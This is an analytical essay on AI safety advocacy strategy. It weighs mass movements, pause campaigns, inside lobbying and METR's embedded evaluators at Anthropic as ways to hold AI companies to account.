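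Opponents of GM crops had almost no allies at Monsanto, but many of the people most worried about AI help to build it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and OpenAI, where Coxon had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), then estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’*, 2026).

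Campaigners' mostly mistaken claims about the safety of GM food are therefore weak evidence about whether AI campaigners are wrong. A better precedent is the nuclear hearings of the 1970s, where an outside group publicised doubts held by the regulator's own experts. Harrison, replying to readers as charlieh943, suggested another, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which was founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project. Expert opinion doesn't establish that AI campaigners are right, because Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and other informed people disagree. Franzen, for example, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Adversarial campaigns may now also alienate sympathetic employees whose evidence they need, a risk that GM protesters hardly faced.

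### Whether to build a mass movement

People who want AI made safer disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues that trying to build one would do more harm than good. Leicht thinks people join a movement for its specific demands and feel betrayed when its leaders change those demands. Useful AI policy has to change often because the methods behind the most dangerous systems keep changing. A movement formed to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or to regulate anything trained with more than 10^25 calculations would now be stuck with an unworkable demand.

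Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, had already offered an answer to this in 2023, arguing that advocates only need to tell politicians what a law should achieve and can leave the drafting to others. She wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until it is safe to proceed, a demand that doesn't go out of date when models improve. She thinks a halt would make developers prove their products safe, much as REACH does for chemicals.

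It does ask for far more than a testing law. Elmore also acknowledges the danger that, if governments limited computing power while researchers kept finding better training methods, lifting the limit could produce a sudden leap in what models can do. She mentions raising the limit on a schedule as one remedy, but that would bring back the changing technical numbers that a simple demand was supposed to avoid. So Leicht's premise holds for any campaign to influence the details of a law, but is weaker for one that aims only to stop something.

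In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical aims reduced support for a group more than radical tactics did. It is uncertain whether the public would see a pause as radical. In several 2023 polls, between 51% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, but the wording generally described a temporary one, not Elmore's indefinite halt.

Leicht's next premise is that AI safety campaigners can't tell whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be harmful. For instance, if developers stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally, the public might relax while the danger grew.

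People would at least know whether governments had adopted Elmore's pause, but they still wouldn't know how much safer it had made them. This is less of a problem for Douglas's proposal to hold companies publicly to account, because outsiders can often check whether a company kept a particular promise, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI's safety framework. The new duties to report incidents will also provide some figures, but these need careful reading, because reported incidents may rise when companies become more honest and fall when they become better at hiding them.

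The premise about allies has the best support. Leicht expects a movement that began with catastrophic risk to become mainly about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies in general. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, while Ohio towns passed restrictions on data centres with about 70% of the vote.

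Alex McCoy of the political advocacy group Humans First draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will pass some AI legislation and that organised constituencies will shape it, so safety advocates who stay out will get nothing. Elmore adds that a pause would help with every kind of AI harm, and that a broad coalition is harder for either party to claim or dismiss.

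The earlier cases suggest that both sides are partly right. People with different aims can block something together because they only have to agree on refusing it. European farmers, shoppers and environmentalists did this with GM food, and musicians, children's groups and governors did it with preemption in 2025. Writing a good rule requires agreement on details, and an ally who mainly wants lower electricity bills may accept a deal that delivers only that. A mass movement is therefore better suited to winning a pause or defending existing state laws than to obtaining competent safety tests.

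Leicht also fears that opponents will call public concern fake once they learn that donors paid to organise it. Leicht says the resistance to preemption impressed senators because it looked spontaneous. The administration did attack effective altruism a year later. But Leicht wrote that officials were already watching where safety groups got their money, so a movement can't be the only cause of the attacks. Most Americans also still wanted more regulation afterwards. The charge seems to be a bigger threat to funders and the experts they support than to public opinion.

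A movement's excesses might also hurt experts. Research on radical flanks suggests that moderates gain only when the public can tell them apart from the radicals, which is difficult if the two groups share funders and friends. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some organisations do keep their distance. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He had been in the job for little more than two weeks. Sherman said he regretted the language.

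There is also some evidence that campaigners can speak openly about extinction and still get meetings with politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 lawmakers have backed its campaign on extinction risks and binding regulation, according to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). Lawmakers give up little by signing, and those who agreed to a briefing may have been sympathetic already, so this is better evidence of access than of influence.

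Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for real constituents such as artists, workers or young people. The model is Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on child abuse imagery. The GM study also recommends artists as allies. Narrow groups would be harder to discredit together, and they would be more open about their different aims. But those aims would still differ, since artists who win a copyright law have no particular reason to demand safety tests.

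### Working from the inside

Those who favour inside advocacy say that campaigners underrate it because they can't see it. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, describes the work of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that he co-founded. About 70% of that work is private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He estimates that two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament, and that a campaigner who arrives with a prepared speech can lose their trust in one meeting. CeSIA instead tries to help with whatever an official is working on that month. In this way, for example, it made sure that an international reporting scheme for AI companies, designed under the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), included questions about whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk.

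Influence of this kind can disappear when the official leaves. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Transformer counts among the inside game's successes. Such influence is also hard to verify. Charbel-Raphael measures CeSIA's success partly by how often official documents adopt its recommendations, but officials are most likely to adopt what they already found acceptable. A commenter on *The invisible side of AI governance* who works closely with the French system disputed how much insiders had achieved. Charbel-Raphael replied that the post had left that question open.

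*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) gives a different reason for restraint. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, observed that AI safety groups raise a lot of money, place allies in governments and companies, and try to keep some research secret. Outsiders resist because they can't tell whether these groups want to protect the public or gain power. Ngo recommends work that looks legitimate to outsiders, such as informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power over AI. Ngo also recommends supporting competent decision-makers, even if they aren't yet worried about AI.

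This argument counts against quiet influence as much as confrontation, because outsiders fear exactly that kind of secret network of friendly officials. In a later review posted below the essay, the reviewer objects that Ngo underestimated polarization. The reviewer thinks American elections will divide the parties over any issue that becomes prominent enough, so advocates must choose between attention and consensus. The history of climate policy supports that worry, but American attitudes to GM food stayed nonpartisan through years of publicity.

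Most participants accept that cooperative and adversarial advocacy can help each other. Douglas compares them to a good cop and a bad cop. Elmore's example is farm animal welfare, where companies accept modest reforms from one group partly because a more radical group might break into their farms and film them. The threat of a boycott works the same way in Daubanes and Rochet's model. The strongest earlier case is the Lautenberg Act, which EDF negotiated while other groups held out for better terms and got them.

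Even CeSIA depends on public opinion. It assures advisers that supporting international limits on AI is politically safe by citing a poll in which the French favoured such limits by nine to one. Charbel-Raphael says an early draft of his post claimed that the public had no power. He dropped the claim, partly because public anger at data centres had undone so much of the industry's lobbying before the midterms.

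But Douglas points out that people choose between the inside role of good cop and the outside role of bad cop according to their local incentives. Douglas expects those incentives to favour the inside more as Anthropic's employees and OpenAI's foundation give more money. If almost everyone wants to be the good cop, the companies have little to fear from refusing the good cop's offer.

The disagreement is sharpest over whether people worried about AI should work at AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the view that safety-minded companies should stop on their own and that their employees should resign and warn the public. Alexander prefers a global pause but wants a fallback in case the race continues. In that fallback, the safety-minded companies would stay ahead, pause together near the most dangerous point and use the time to work on alignment. The pause could last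 as long as their lead over the nearest rival, for example two months.

Buterin replies that each company in a race can reason this way about itself, and that a plan that relies on the good side winning gives everyone else a reason to race. Alexander is right that one company leaving might achieve little if the others carried on. But the fallback also requires the public to trust that a company will stop when it has the most to lose by stopping, and outsiders have had few ways to check.

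### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators are the closest thing AI has to Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outsiders work inside it and called on its competitors to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

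METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. According to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian report on the agreement, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, but may not reveal what was deleted. A company that abused this right would therefore risk some embarrassment.

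METR had already worked with Anthropic on several reviews of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The formal models support this kind of access when the disputed facts are hidden and technical.

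The arrangement is much weaker than tripartism, in which the third party shares the regulator's power to proceed against the firm. METR can only publish. It can't fine Anthropic, delay a model or take the company to court. Anthropic also chose METR. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors answer to an agency that can punish the bank.

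Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR also has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works alongside some of those people in the shared office Constellation. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, a sensible rule that doesn't cover friendship. Gyges thinks METR's staff might fail the independence test that accountants must pass. However, few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked or socialised with developers, so an evaluator with no ties to the industry might lack the knowledge to spot problems.

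Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rivals to be able to replace a captured watchdog. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators could check one another's conclusions, but if the company chooses which evaluators get access, they may also compete to please it.

Anthropic could also end the access. Leading AI companies promised in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators or auditors, but *Have we already lost?* (2026), whose author helped propose the companies' voluntary safety policies, expresses doubt that voluntary commitments will hold. A law could require access, let a public agency choose the evaluators and attach consequences to their findings. The law that California passed omitted the outside audits proposed in SB 1047. Evaluators can't restore those audits alone, and those who need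 a company's permission to do their work may hesitate to campaign for them. Outside groups don't need that permission, and METR's published findings could give them better evidence for a mandatory audit than they had in 2024.
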